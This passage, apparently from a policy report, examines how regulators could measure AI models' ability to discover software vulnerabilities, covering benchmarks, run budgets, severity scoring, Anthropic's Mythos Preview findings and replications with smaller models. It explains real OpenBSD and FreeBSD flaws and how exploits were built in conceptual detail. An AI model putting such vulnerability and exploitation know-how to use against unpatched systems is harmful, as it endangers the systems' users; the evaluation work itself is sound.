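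Reliability also affected the scores. Two of the leading systems stopped working partway through, and a third found more than 1,200 inputs that triggered the same flaw and then crashed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, slides from the announcement of the results, shows that this is the cost per successful submission, not per flaw found. A submission could be an input, a repair, an assessment of somebody else's report, or a bundle of these. Total spending was $359,000, or about $6,600 for each distinct planted flaw, including the cost of repairs and of several teams finding the same flaw.

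The competition used the models of mid-2025, so its scores don't show what current models can do. DARPA then offered the finalists another $1.4 million to use their systems to find and fix flaws in important real software. By March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive, they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite, and earned $830,000. The teams had to modify their systems for this work, partly because real flaws differ from planted ones. The main weakness of a test with planted flaws is that it only measures how well a model finds the kinds of flaws the tester thought to write.

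### Searching live software

The most direct way to measure discovery is to give a model the current version of a program and see what vulnerabilities it finds. A finding counts when the maintainers confirm it or it gets a CVE number. This is the only one of the four methods that requires the model to find a previously unknown vulnerability.

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on 431 software projects. GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes, which the researchers traced to seven zero-days. GPT-5 caused 56 crashes and found 22 zero-days. Both models found four of the same flaws, so the total was 25. GPT-5, the stronger model, missed three of the seven flaws that GPT-4.1 found, which suggests that its recall was far from complete.

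Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate how many fish are in a lake. If the two searches were independent, these models could find about 7 × 22 ÷ 4, or 38, flaws in total. The true number is probably higher, because both models will tend to find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones. A regulator could use the same method to roughly estimate recall in live software, but would need several quite different searches.

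Counting CVEs is easier but much less reliable. When Wang and colleagues published, they had confirmed 34 zero-days found by the models, including nine from the main test, but only four had CVE numbers. A count of CVEs at that point would have missed the other 30.

A rise in CVEs can also come from more searching. Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity flaws disclosed by 21 organisations that had used Mythos Preview. The count was 142% above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Mythos Preview may be far better at finding flaws than earlier models, or the increase may come from extra searching, as Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free usage. Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on running them. Separating the two explanations would require running an older model on the same code with the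 same budget.

According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview reported one real flaw in cURL, of low severity, and four false positives. Its precision, the share of reported flaws that are real, was therefore 20%, yet the maintainers remarked on how few false positives there were. Earlier tools had already searched cURL thoroughly and left little to find. If the code had contained 40 more flaws that the model could spot, the same four false positives would have given a precision of 91%. Precision therefore depends on the software as well as the model, and a developer can raise it by testing the model on software that nobody has checked.

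Outsiders usually can't verify a new vulnerability in live software until there is a fix. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report from a company that tests AI models, describes a zero-day in a widely used open-source database that would let an attacker run code on the server. Irregular withheld the database's name and the technical details because people may still be running vulnerable copies. That was responsible, but readers have to take Irregular's word for the finding. The usual 90-day deadline for a fix is far longer than the four weeks between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and the model's release, so a regulator who waited for public confirmation would have been too late to act before the release.

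### Measuring the length of a task

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of the hacking tasks a model can complete on its own. Its testers give a model a self-contained target system and ask it to find and exploit a weakness. They measure each task's length by estimating how long a human expert would need to complete it. By comparing success rates on short and long tasks, they work out the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, called its time horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

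According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, the institute estimated in November 2025 that time horizons were doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, it estimated that they had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, or growing nearly sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, though AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster one.

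The 4.7-month figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. The time horizons are less certain. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests cannot show how long a task would have to be before the model started to fail.

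AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write, and uses only a simple scaffold. Without the token limit, the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. In its simulations of attacks on whole networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and finds that models would probably do better with still more. The 2.5 million token limit makes it possible to compare models with each other, but the results understate what a well-funded attacker could do.

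The bigger problem for a discovery threshold is that AISI's tasks combine finding a weakness with exploiting it, so a model that was excellent at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them would get a low score. AISI's measure is better suited to tracking how fast overall hacking ability is improving.

### Why one model can get very different scores

A model's score can depend as much on how hard testers try to bring out its abilities as on the model itself. In CyberGym's 2025 tests, GPT-5 reproduced 7.7% of flaws when set to reason as little as possible before each step, and 22.0% when set to reason a lot. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, scored about 2.5%, partly because it kept stopping to ask for confirmation. The tests had no user to answer it, whereas an attacker would have told it to continue.

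Sonnet 5 scored 0 on both CyberGym and the OSS-Fuzz test with its normal safeguards on. By default, Anthropic does not block Sonnet 5 from detecting vulnerabilities, so its classifiers presumably blocked the crashing inputs that both tests require. A regulator has to decide whether to test a model with its safeguards, which shows what an ordinary customer can do, or without them, which shows what someone could do after stealing the model or getting past its safeguards.

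The scaffold also affects scores, though it is hard to say by how much. Microsoft's MDASH system, in which several models and specialised agents debate their findings, scored about five points higher on CyberGym than Mythos Preview alone. MDASH also uses a different mix of models, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the scaffold. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 in four scaffolds and got similar scores from each, but each scaffold solved different tasks. Together they solved 18.4% of the tasks, nearly twice as many as the best one alone. The researchers took this as a sign that the scaffolds complement each other, though some of the gain must also come from having four tries instead of one.

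Extra tries add up quickly. Suppose a model finds a particular flaw in 5% of its runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that it finds the flaw at least once in *n* runs is

1 − 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>

The number of runs allowed in a test can determine whether a regulator restricts a model. Suppose a regulator plants 100 flaws and restricts models that find at least half of them. If a model has a 5% chance of finding each flaw in any run, and the runs are independent, its chance of finding a given flaw at least once is 5% with one run, 40% with ten and 92% with 50. On average, the model would find about five of the 100 flaws with one run, well below the threshold. It would find about 51 with 14 runs, just above the threshold, and about 92 with 50.

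The average from a single run does not show how much additional runs would help, either. Another model might have a 10% chance of finding each of 50 flaws and no chance of finding the other 50. It would also find about five flaws in one run, but after 50 runs it would have found nearly all of the 50 it can find. The first model would eventually find almost twice as many.

Developers do not agree on how many attempts to allow. Epoch AI's survey of hacking tests includes scores based on one, eight, 12 and 16 attempts. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would score about 5%, 34%, 46% and 56% under those rules. A single attempt is a particularly poor guide to what attackers can do, because they can keep trying. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD used a thousand attempts, which would probably catch a flaw that the model finds only three times in a thousand.

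More runs also produce more false positives. If a model makes one false report in every five runs, 50 runs will produce about ten, and somebody has to sort them from the real finding. For memory errors, a crash automatically shows which reports are real. Logic flaws may have no such check, so extra runs help less unless an expert can review the results.

Hints and training data can push a score upwards. CyberGym's descriptions are hints, and so are entry points, which direct the model to code that handles outside data. Models may also remember flaws from their training. Wang and colleagues tested for this by comparing each model's success rate on flaws that became public before and after its training data ended. They found no statistically significant difference in any of four models, although GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The later groups contained only 88 to 142 flaws,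 so the comparison could easily have missed a real effect.

It would also be hard to repeat now. The newest flaw in CyberGym dates from April 2025, so training data collected after that could include every flaw in the benchmark. A good score from a model trained on such data might reflect skill, memory or both.

A saturated test hides differences between models instead of inflating their scores. *Section 3*, a summary of Anthropic's testing of Mythos Preview, reports that both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 got perfect scores on Cybench, a set of 40 practice hacking challenges. A regulator using Cybench could not have told the two models apart, although Anthropic was selling Opus 4.6 to the public and withholding Mythos Preview.

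### What a regulator could check

CyberGym is the easiest of these tests to reproduce because the tasks are public, each runs in its own software container, and scoring is automatic. In 2025 a full run cost about $3,000 in model usage. At that price, even 50 runs would cost $150,000, which a government can afford, and it could use the results to check a developer's published score. The test would be a poor basis for a threshold, though, because it is nearly saturated, its answers may be in the training data, and the model is told what to look for.

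AISI already runs its own tests and tested Mythos Preview before its release, so it doesn't have to trust the developer's score. Other researchers have to trust AISI's score unless it shares the tasks. A regulator could also commission planted flaws, keep them secret and replace them after each use. This would avoid most of the problems with training data and give a true figure for recall. Skilled people would have to write the flaws to make them resemble real ones, and the regulator would learn little about AI from flaws that an ordinary fuzzer can find.

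A regulator has to trust Anthropic's report of its OSS-Fuzz results, because the company built the test, chose the entry points and ran the models. The programs are open source, so a regulator could build a similar test. When a developer claims to have found zero-days in live software, maintainers can confirm each flaw, privately if necessary, but they can't see how many runs the search took, what it cost or how many false reports the developer discarded before contacting them. A regulator would need the developer's complete logs to get those figures and judge how good the model is.

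Even when the regulator owns the test, the developer has to provide the version it intends to release, with the safeguards off, and early enough for the regulator to act on the result. AISI found that a newer version of Mythos Preview did better than the one it had tested first, so a score from an early version may be out of date by launch.

A regulator with that access could measure discovery well enough to compare models. It would have to fix the number of runs and the budget in advance, try more than one scaffold, run an older model under the same conditions, and publish precision alongside recall. It could then report, for example, that one model finds 60% of a secret set of flaws in 50 runs and another finds 30%. The regulator would still have to choose the number of runs by judging how much money and patience attackers have.

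## How severe and how new the findings are

The number of vulnerabilities a model has found depends on what people count. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. On 2 November 2026 it showed 37,966 suspected flaws, 6,009 that outside reviewers had confirmed, 5,087 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers and 629 that maintainers had fixed. Only 230 CVE numbers had been assigned across all of them.

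Even if people agreed on how many vulnerabilities a model had found, a crash in an obscure program would count the same as a flaw that lets an attacker take over a bank's servers. A regulator also needs to know how much damage each flaw allows and whether anyone already knew about it.

### Four kinds of finding

Severity and novelty together give four kinds of finding:

- Known and minor. Anthropic described the flaws in Amazon's report on Fable 5 this way. A model may simply remember such a flaw from its training data, and an attacker gains little from it, so finding one is almost no evidence of danger.
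- Known and severe. Log4Shell is an example. Finding it may again show only memory. The flaw can still do great harm on machines without the fix, but attackers can usually read about it without a model's help.
- New and minor. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing program that researchers have fuzzed heavily for years. FFmpeg numbers the slices of each video frame and uses the number 65,535 to mean "no slice". A frame with 65,536 slices has a real slice with that number, and the confusion makes the program write outside its buffer. Carlini and colleagues think an attacker would struggle to do more than crash the program. The finding shows skill but little danger.
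- New and severe. In wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices, Mythos Preview found a flaw that lets an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity. A fake bank site could then look genuine. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, describes an exploit that the model built for it. A discovery threshold is meant to catch models that make findings like this one.

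A model's training data cannot describe a flaw that nobody has written about, but it may describe similar ones. Programmers repeat the same mistakes, so a model trained on thousands of examples of buffer overflows may find another in code where nobody had noticed it. That ability would also be useful to attackers, but it is weaker evidence that the model could find an unfamiliar kind of flaw. The OpenBSD and FreeBSD flaws that Carlini and colleagues published for Mythos Preview differ greatly in how closely they resemble known flaws.

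### The OpenBSD and FreeBSD flaws

The OpenBSD flaw is in the code for TCP, the protocol behind most internet connections. TCP numbers every byte so that the receiver can report what has arrived. Since 1998, OpenBSD has let the receiver report separate ranges. If a computer sends bytes 1 to 20 and the other side acknowledges 1 to 10 and 15 to 20, the sender only has to resend 11 to 14. OpenBSD keeps a list of these gaps. When an acknowledgement arrives, it deletes any gap that the new range fills, and adds one to the end of the list if the range reveals a new gap.

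The code contained two mistakes:

1. It checked that the end of the acknowledged range was plausible, but not the start. This is usually harmless, because acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging bytes 1 to 10.
2. If one acknowledgement both deleted the only hole in the list and added a new one, the code tried to attach the new hole to a list entry that no longer existed. That crashed the whole machine.

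One acknowledgement should never be able to both delete the hole and add a new one. Deleting the hole requires a range that starts at or before the hole's beginning, while adding one requires a range that starts after the highest byte acknowledged so far, which comes later. But TCP's numbers return to zero after about 4.3 billion, and OpenBSD decides which of two numbers comes first by taking the shorter way round, as people do with a clock. On a clock, eight is five hours before one and also five hours after three, even though three comes after one. The code never checked the start of the range, so an attacker could place it about 2.1 billion away, roughly halfway round the circle, where it would count as both before the hole and after the highest acknowledged byte.

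Genuine connections don't send such a number, and each mistake looks harmless by itself, which helps explain why the flaw went unnoticed for 27 years. An attacker could use it to crash any OpenBSD machine that answers TCP connections, repeatedly, but not to read or change data. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody knew beforehand which of the thousand runs would succeed. The cost of the whole search, just under $20,000, is a better guide.

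The FreeBSD flaw is much simpler and more dangerous. FreeBSD, another operating system, can share files over a network through a service called NFS. To check who was asking for a file, the service copied part of the incoming message into a 128-byte buffer. The copy started 32 bytes into the buffer, leaving room for 96 bytes, but the length check allowed 400. An attacker could write up to 304 bytes past the end of the buffer, as in the surname program, and take complete control of the server over the internet without a password.

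The flaw in FreeBSD's NFS server may have lasted 17 years partly because the code looked protected. A compiler can place a secret value after a buffer and make the program stop if an overflow changes it. But FreeBSD's compiler settings added this protection only to functions containing character arrays, and the programmer had declared this buffer as an integer array. FreeBSD also didn't randomize the kernel's location in memory. An attacker still needed the server's identity number and approximate start time, but servers running a newer version of NFS gave these to anyone who asked. Carlini and colleagues suggest that people also skip such code because they assume someone has already checked it. Mythos Preview searched hundreds of files for several hours, found the flaw and wrote a working exploit without human help.

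The OpenBSD flaw was harder to find than the FreeBSD flaw but is less severe. The OpenBSD crash scores 7.5 on CVSS, and the FreeBSD takeover scores 9.8 if an analyst considers the attack simple. If the analyst considers it complex because the attacker must first learn the start time, it scores 8.1, which is high but not critical. A threshold that counted only critical flaws would exclude the OpenBSD flaw, which is better evidence of the model's skill, and might exclude the FreeBSD flaw too.

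### The claim of "thousands"

In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that Mythos Preview had found thousands more high- and critical-severity flaws. Outsiders could not check this, because Anthropic was keeping the details of nearly all the findings secret until maintainers had fixed them. The evidence was a sample of 198 reports that Anthropic's contractors had reviewed. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%.

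The sampling error in the 89% figure is probably no more than about four percentage points either way. Anthropic's choice of reports matters more, because the company sent contractors the findings that looked most severe, and these may not have resembled the rest.

Anthropic's May report gave results from a larger sample. Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of its findings high or critical. Six security firms, and occasionally Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical. Among the real findings, the share was 69%. The April figure measured something slightly different, but the large gap between the two suggests that the first sample was unusually favourable to the model. Using the 62.4% rate, Anthropic projected nearly 3,900 severe flaws in open-source software.

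Anthropic reported that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 severe flaws, but gave no details about most of them. The Schneier on Security blog post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) objected that Anthropic was just saying "trust us".

The best outside evidence on the partners comes from public disclosures. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 large US firms that had access to Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian technology firms that did not. Relative to the firms without access, those with access more than doubled their disclosures and published about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws, so minor flaws can't explain the whole increase.

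The extra disclosures came to about 36 a month per firm, or roughly 470 a month for all 13. That is far short of 10,000, but the partners had not yet disclosed most of their findings, and companies often fix flaws in their own online services without disclosing them. Mosk also cautions that Anthropic chose which firms got access and that Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules.

Maintainers rated the open-source flaws lower than the security firms did. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares the model's ratings with maintainers' ratings for findings where Anthropic had published both. The model rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells its own vulnerability data. Maintainers may want to play down flaws in their software, but they also know best how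 people use it.

By 2 November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates, about one in six, and confirmed 94.2% of those as real. That rate is generous because it includes flaws that had already been reported and ones maintainers do not intend to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). On 30 November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) still gave the November totals for reported and fixed flaws.

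In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity questions the confirmation rate because Anthropic had marked 1,654 findings as duplicates and withdrawn another 419. He takes the duplicates as a sign that other people found the flaws while Anthropic was waiting to report them. He has probably misread the label, which Anthropic uses when two of its own findings turn out to be the same bug.

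Earlier totals were too high, partly because they included duplicates. In October, Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). In November, after Anthropic had stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings, the total was 3,225.

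Garrity's count of repairs is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's. He found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger, the detailed list that accompanies the dashboard, while the dashboard shows 629. But he also found 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic in public records, nearly twice the dashboard's 230, so the discrepancies do not all favor Anthropic.

By December 2026, the claim of thousands of severe flaws had held up as an estimate, but outsiders could not confirm it by counting. If the share of findings that security firms judged real and the maintainers' lower severity ratings both applied to the 6,202 findings from May, a little over 3,000 would be real and severe. This assumes that the checked findings resemble the unchecked ones. Across all severities, the programme had produced 733 CVE numbers and GitHub security advisories, some for the same flaw and many not yet public.

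### What maintainers receive

Daniel Stenberg has seen AI-written reports on cURL improve greatly within about a year. His team received 185 reports in 2025, and fewer than 5% described a real security problem, according to KIOS. He was convinced that AI had produced the bogus ones, and they became so common that he stopped paying bug bounties. By April 2026 he said almost all the bad reports had gone. In the first three months of 2026, the team fixed more vulnerabilities than in either of the previous two full years.

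Most of the problems that AI finds in cURL are still minor. In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source programs and lets maintainers check the results themselves. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the first delivery contained 45 claimed vulnerabilities, of which the scanner had rated one medium severity and the rest low. The maintainers agreed that five were vulnerabilities, all low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. The last was completely wrong, and the suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it was supposed to remove.

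The scanner found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases (91%), but only five (11%) were vulnerabilities. The 91% is close to the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard, which also counts real bugs that maintainers may not consider security problems. Anthropic's reviewers and Stenberg may therefore be describing findings of similar quality but defining "vulnerability" differently.

cURL is a hard test because it has already been searched so thoroughly, and its maintainers had recently raised their standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Stenberg still concludes that the reports are of high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". He complains that they are too long and often describe problems no user has encountered, and he may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

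Checking reports takes maintainers' time away from other work. cURL's maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July to rest and catch up. In the autumn, a report of one serious flaw led them to bring a release forward by a few weeks. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced that the release would fix this flaw, which the project rated high severity, and 21 less serious ones. The project had published only two high-severity flaws since 2021. That one flaw changed the team's plans more than the 36 ordinary bugs from OSS Scanner did, although someone judging by count alone would expect the opposite.

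### What a severity score leaves out

Stenberg writes that cURL's maintainers "basically don’t believe in CVSS scoring" and sort flaws into four severity levels instead. One reason to distrust the scores is that analysts usually rate each flaw by itself, while an attacker can combine several.

A threshold that counted only flaws scoring 7.0 or more under CVSS 3.1 would ignore a model that found only lower-scoring flaws, even if an attacker could combine them into a serious exploit. For example, a flaw that shows someone with an ordinary account where the Linux kernel sits in memory scores 3.3, which is low. A separate flaw that lets the same person overwrite kernel memory scores 5.5, which is medium, if they can only crash the machine because Linux shuffles the memory layout. With both flaws, the attacker knows where to write and can take over the machine, which scores 7.8, or high. Carlini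 and colleagues had nearly a dozen examples of Mythos Preview combining two, three or four Linux flaws into a working exploit.

Severity scores can also exaggerate the danger. Mythos Preview found many Linux flaws that let an attacker write outside a buffer, in many cases over a network. An analyst who assumed the worst would score such a flaw as critical, but after several thousand scans the model had failed to exploit any of them remotely, because Linux has several layers of defence. By November, VulnCheck had found attackers using only two of the 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, though many had been public for only a short time.

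Reading the code can lead an analyst to underestimate a vulnerability's severity. Carlini and colleagues write that they might have dismissed the FreeBSD overflow as impossible to exploit, because they would have expected the compiler's protection to stop it. They only learned that the protection was missing when the model tried to write an exploit.

### What a threshold would need

To count only new and severe flaws, a regulator would need reviewers who do not work for the developer and who choose which findings to check. By checking a random sample of 200, they could estimate the share of severe flaws among a model's findings to within about seven percentage points. Anthropic's contractors had reviewed almost that many reports by the time it announced Mythos Preview, so a check this size seems feasible before release. Reviewers should rate each flaw without seeing the model's rating, which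 might influence them. The regulator would also have to decide in advance whose rating counts, since security firms seem more inclined than maintainers to call a flaw severe.

To decide whether a flaw is new, reviewers would look for its first public trace, such as a CVE entry, a discussion or a repair in the code, and count the flaw as new only if that trace appeared after the search began. The end of the model's training data would not be a sufficient cut-off if the model had internet access, because it could look up flaws disclosed later. The model should also search the latest version of the program, because it might otherwise find a flaw that maintainers had already repaired.

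Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic was slow to report its findings, so some of these flaws may have been new when the model found them. To tell whether such flaws were new, a regulator needs proof of when the model found each one.

For each finding on its ledger, Anthropic already publishes a hash, a string of characters calculated from the written report. Changing one letter of the report would produce a different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the report. When Anthropic later releases the report, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the text existed when the hash was published. The discovery dates still come from Anthropic's own records, and the company has updated the ledger only occasionally, in batches. A regulator could avoid relying on those records by collecting the hashes itself during the test.

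A hash cannot prove that a flaw is real, or that no intelligence agency had secretly found it first. A date test also counts a variant of a familiar mistake as new. Thousands of overflows similar to the FreeBSD flaw were already public, yet it would pass the test as easily as the OpenBSD flaw. Reviewers could record the closest known flaw for each finding, but they would often disagree about how close it was.

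The regulator would also need a rule for chains, which combine several flaws in one attack. It could count each chain once and rate it by what it lets an attacker do. Counting CVE numbers instead could count a chain more than once, because Anthropic lists one way of taking over a FreeBSD machine under two numbers, one for each flaw.

Deciding which chains to include is harder. If the rule covers only chains proven to work, testers have to build exploits or let the model build them, and the threshold shifts from measuring discovery towards measuring exploitation. If it covers any chain that seems possible, almost every flaw that reveals memory addresses could qualify, because such flaws are useful in many attacks. As a compromise, the regulator could give experts a fixed time, perhaps a week for each program, to combine the flaws the model found, and then rate the best result. But a model's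 rating would then depend partly on which experts the regulator hired.

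## What public and open-weight models can already find

A model that finds severe new flaws may add little to what attackers can do if they could find the same flaws with a model that is already public. Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the security company AISLE claimed that this was largely true of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. AISLE sells a system that finds and repairs vulnerabilities using various developers' models, so it benefits if customers believe they don't need Mythos.

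### AISLE's test of small models

In April 2026, Stanislav Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* giving the vulnerable FreeBSD and OpenBSD code to eight cheap models, most of them open-weight.

For the FreeBSD flaw, AISLE gave the models the one function that contained the overflow, so they did not have to search the codebase for it. AISLE told them that the function handled credentials sent over the network and that the length of the copied data came from the incoming message, then asked them to assess the function for vulnerabilities. Each model answered in a single reply, without tools or any way to run the code.

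All eight models flagged the overflow. The smallest was GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters for each token and cost $0.11 per million tokens. It also worked out correctly how far an attacker could write past the end of the buffer. This is stronger evidence of ability than flagging the overflow, because a model that called every function vulnerable would have flagged it too.

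The OpenBSD flaw was much harder for the models, even with a hint about numbers wrapping round to zero. Only GPT-OSS-120b, a larger version of the smallest model, explained the whole flaw, and its proposed fix was essentially the one OpenBSD's developers had made. Kimi K2 explained part of it. DeepSeek R1 identified that the code could use a list entry that no longer existed, but dismissed the wraparound that lets an attacker cause this. Qwen3 32B, which had done well on the FreeBSD flaw, called the OpenBSD code "robust to such scenarios".

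AISLE also asked most of the models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and all of those it asked sketched a plausible method. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* credits them with working out why the operating system's main protections did not apply, but AISLE had already told them this in its question. The real exploit needed more than 1,000 bytes of attack data, and only about 304 fitted into the overflow, so Mythos Preview split the data across 15 requests. None of the small models suggested this, though several proposed other ways round the limit, such as a much shorter attack that first gives an ordinary user full control of the machine. AISLE did not test these alternatives on a real system.

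A third test used a short piece of Java that looks as if it passes a user's input into a database query but discards it. GPT-OSS-20b and DeepSeek R1 detected this, while most of the 13 Anthropic models did not. Fort concludes that ability in cybersecurity is "jagged", with no model best at everything. The example is weak evidence about current models, because AISLE first ran the test in May 2025 and the code was almost certainly in the models' training data. Claude Opus 4.6 passes the test.

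Commentators sometimes claimed more for the test than Fort did. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* says that AISLE replicated many of Anthropic's published anecdotes, but AISLE tested only two, and only for whether models could recognise the flaw once somebody had found the right function.

### Why isolating the code matters

One objection to AISLE's test is that finding the right function takes most of the effort. A commenter in the forum thread *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the test to telling a needle from a single straw. The commenter added that the models found all 18 real flaws but also wrongly flagged 12 of 18 sound samples.

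Fort's results support that count. After a reader noticed that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD function, AISLE ran six models three times each on the old and new versions. All 18 runs on the old version found the flaw, and 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired version reported one that was no longer there. A seventh model, run fewer times, brings the totals to 20 of 20 and 13 of 19. Three models reported a flaw in the repaired code every time. The usual false claim was that an attacker could supply a negative length, which FreeBSD's code does not allow.

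Suppose a program has 1,000 functions and one of them contains a flaw. At the rates in AISLE's test, a scan of every function would produce:

True reports = 1 × 18/18 = 1

False alarms = 999 × 12/18 = 666

Only one report in 667 would be right. If a specialist took half an hour to check each report, finding the real flaw could take eight working weeks. In AISLE's original test, by contrast, every function given to the models from the FreeBSD and OpenBSD code was vulnerable, so false alarms could not occur.

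The calculation probably exaggerates the problem, because all 18 "sound" samples were the same repaired function. That function still copies data from the network into a small buffer, and only a short check makes it safe. Most functions contain nothing that suspicious, so the models would presumably flag fewer of them. But even a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce ten false reports for the one real flaw. The rate would have to be about 0.1% for half the reports to be right.

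GPT-OSS-120b made no mistakes in its three runs on the repaired code. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a model that was wrong half the time would still make no mistakes in three runs one time in eight.

### Scanning without being told where to look

Fort accepts that isolating the function gave the models their best chance. His reply is that a good scaffold does the isolating, and that cheap models can afford to read everything. To test this he built a deliberately simple scanner called nano-analyzer. Fort, in *System Over Model*, describes how it treats each file:

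1. A cheap model writes a security briefing on the file, noting where outside data enters and which buffers have a fixed size.
2. A second request uses the briefing, along with examples of common mistakes, to look for flaws.
3. Further requests try to knock down each finding over several rounds, and can search the rest of the program for relevant code. A last request decides any that remain in doubt.

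Fort first ran six models on the whole 1,653-line file containing the FreeBSD flaw, three times each on the old and repaired versions. They found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs on the old version and wrongly reported it in only one of 18 on the repaired version, far better than 12 of 18. However, Fort describes a correct result on the repaired file as one with no finding related to this flaw, so false alarms about the rest of the file would not have counted.

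Fort then scanned FreeBSD's whole kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines, with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model at the time. This scan, a scan of OpenBSD and all the other tests cost less than $100 in total. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. AISLE checked the 30 to 40 to which the scanner gave the highest confidence ratings and reported several real bugs to FreeBSD. One was a memory error that had apparently been in the networking code for 26 years. Its severity was still undecided when Fort published.

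That is good evidence that a very cheap model can find new bugs in a well-maintained operating system without anyone pointing it to the code. It does not give a false-alarm rate, because Fort does not report how many of the 30 to 40 findings were real, and AISLE did not check the rest. He also admits that the scanner reliably found only a handful of the 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE's commercial system had discovered. His results for known flaws do not include the OpenBSD flaw.

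An independent rerun gives a better idea of the false-positive rate. clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested*, by a security researcher who teaches courses on this kind of tool, describes running AISLE's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models. With Gemma 4 31B, the scanner marked 30 findings as valid. The researcher read them all and found one real bug, a minor one that nobody had been looking for. Gemma missed the famous FreeBSD flaw because it wrongly identified a length check that did not exist. GPT-OSS-20b flagged the flaw, but with too little confidence, so the scanner discarded it.

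Both failures were partly bad luck. When the researcher ran Gemma on the right file another 17 times, it found the flaw every time. GPT-OSS-20b's finding passed review in 11 of 14 further tries. An extra stage, which checked whether an attacker could reach the suspect code, cut Gemma's 30 findings to five. When the researcher gave this stage the real flaw, it kept the flaw in all five trials. A better scaffold therefore removed most of the false alarms without a better model, though someone still had to check the remaining findings.

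In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, measured the effect of isolation more directly. It gave five public models the whole file containing each flaw, then only the vulnerable function, without AISLE's hints. The table shows, for the three closed models, how many of eight runs had a main finding that was at least partly right.

| Model | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function only | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function only |
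|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Models did far better when shown the vulnerable code in isolation, and even a whole file is a small part of an operating system. But Semgrep's claim that no model found either flaw in the whole file depends on strict marking. In seven of its eight runs, Opus 4.6 named a different bug first and then got to the right FreeBSD function. A human reviewer reading the full answer would have seen both the first bug and the right function.

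Vidoc Security, another security firm, got very different results by running Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 inside an open-source coding agent. In its *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models*, both models reproduced the FreeBSD flaw, for less than $30 per file scanned. Opus 4.6 also reproduced the OpenBSD flaw, in all three runs according to The Decoder, while GPT-5.4 missed it each time. Both models only partly identified the FFmpeg and wolfSSL flaws.

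Opus 4.6 went from no successes in eight runs to three in three on the same OpenBSD flaw, apparently because the testers ran it differently. None of these tests included Mythos Preview under the same conditions, so they don't show how far ahead it was. But they make it hard to argue that only Mythos could have found the FreeBSD flaw. The evidence on the OpenBSD flaw is weaker, and in every successful case the testers already knew which file to look at.

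### AISLE's record on live software

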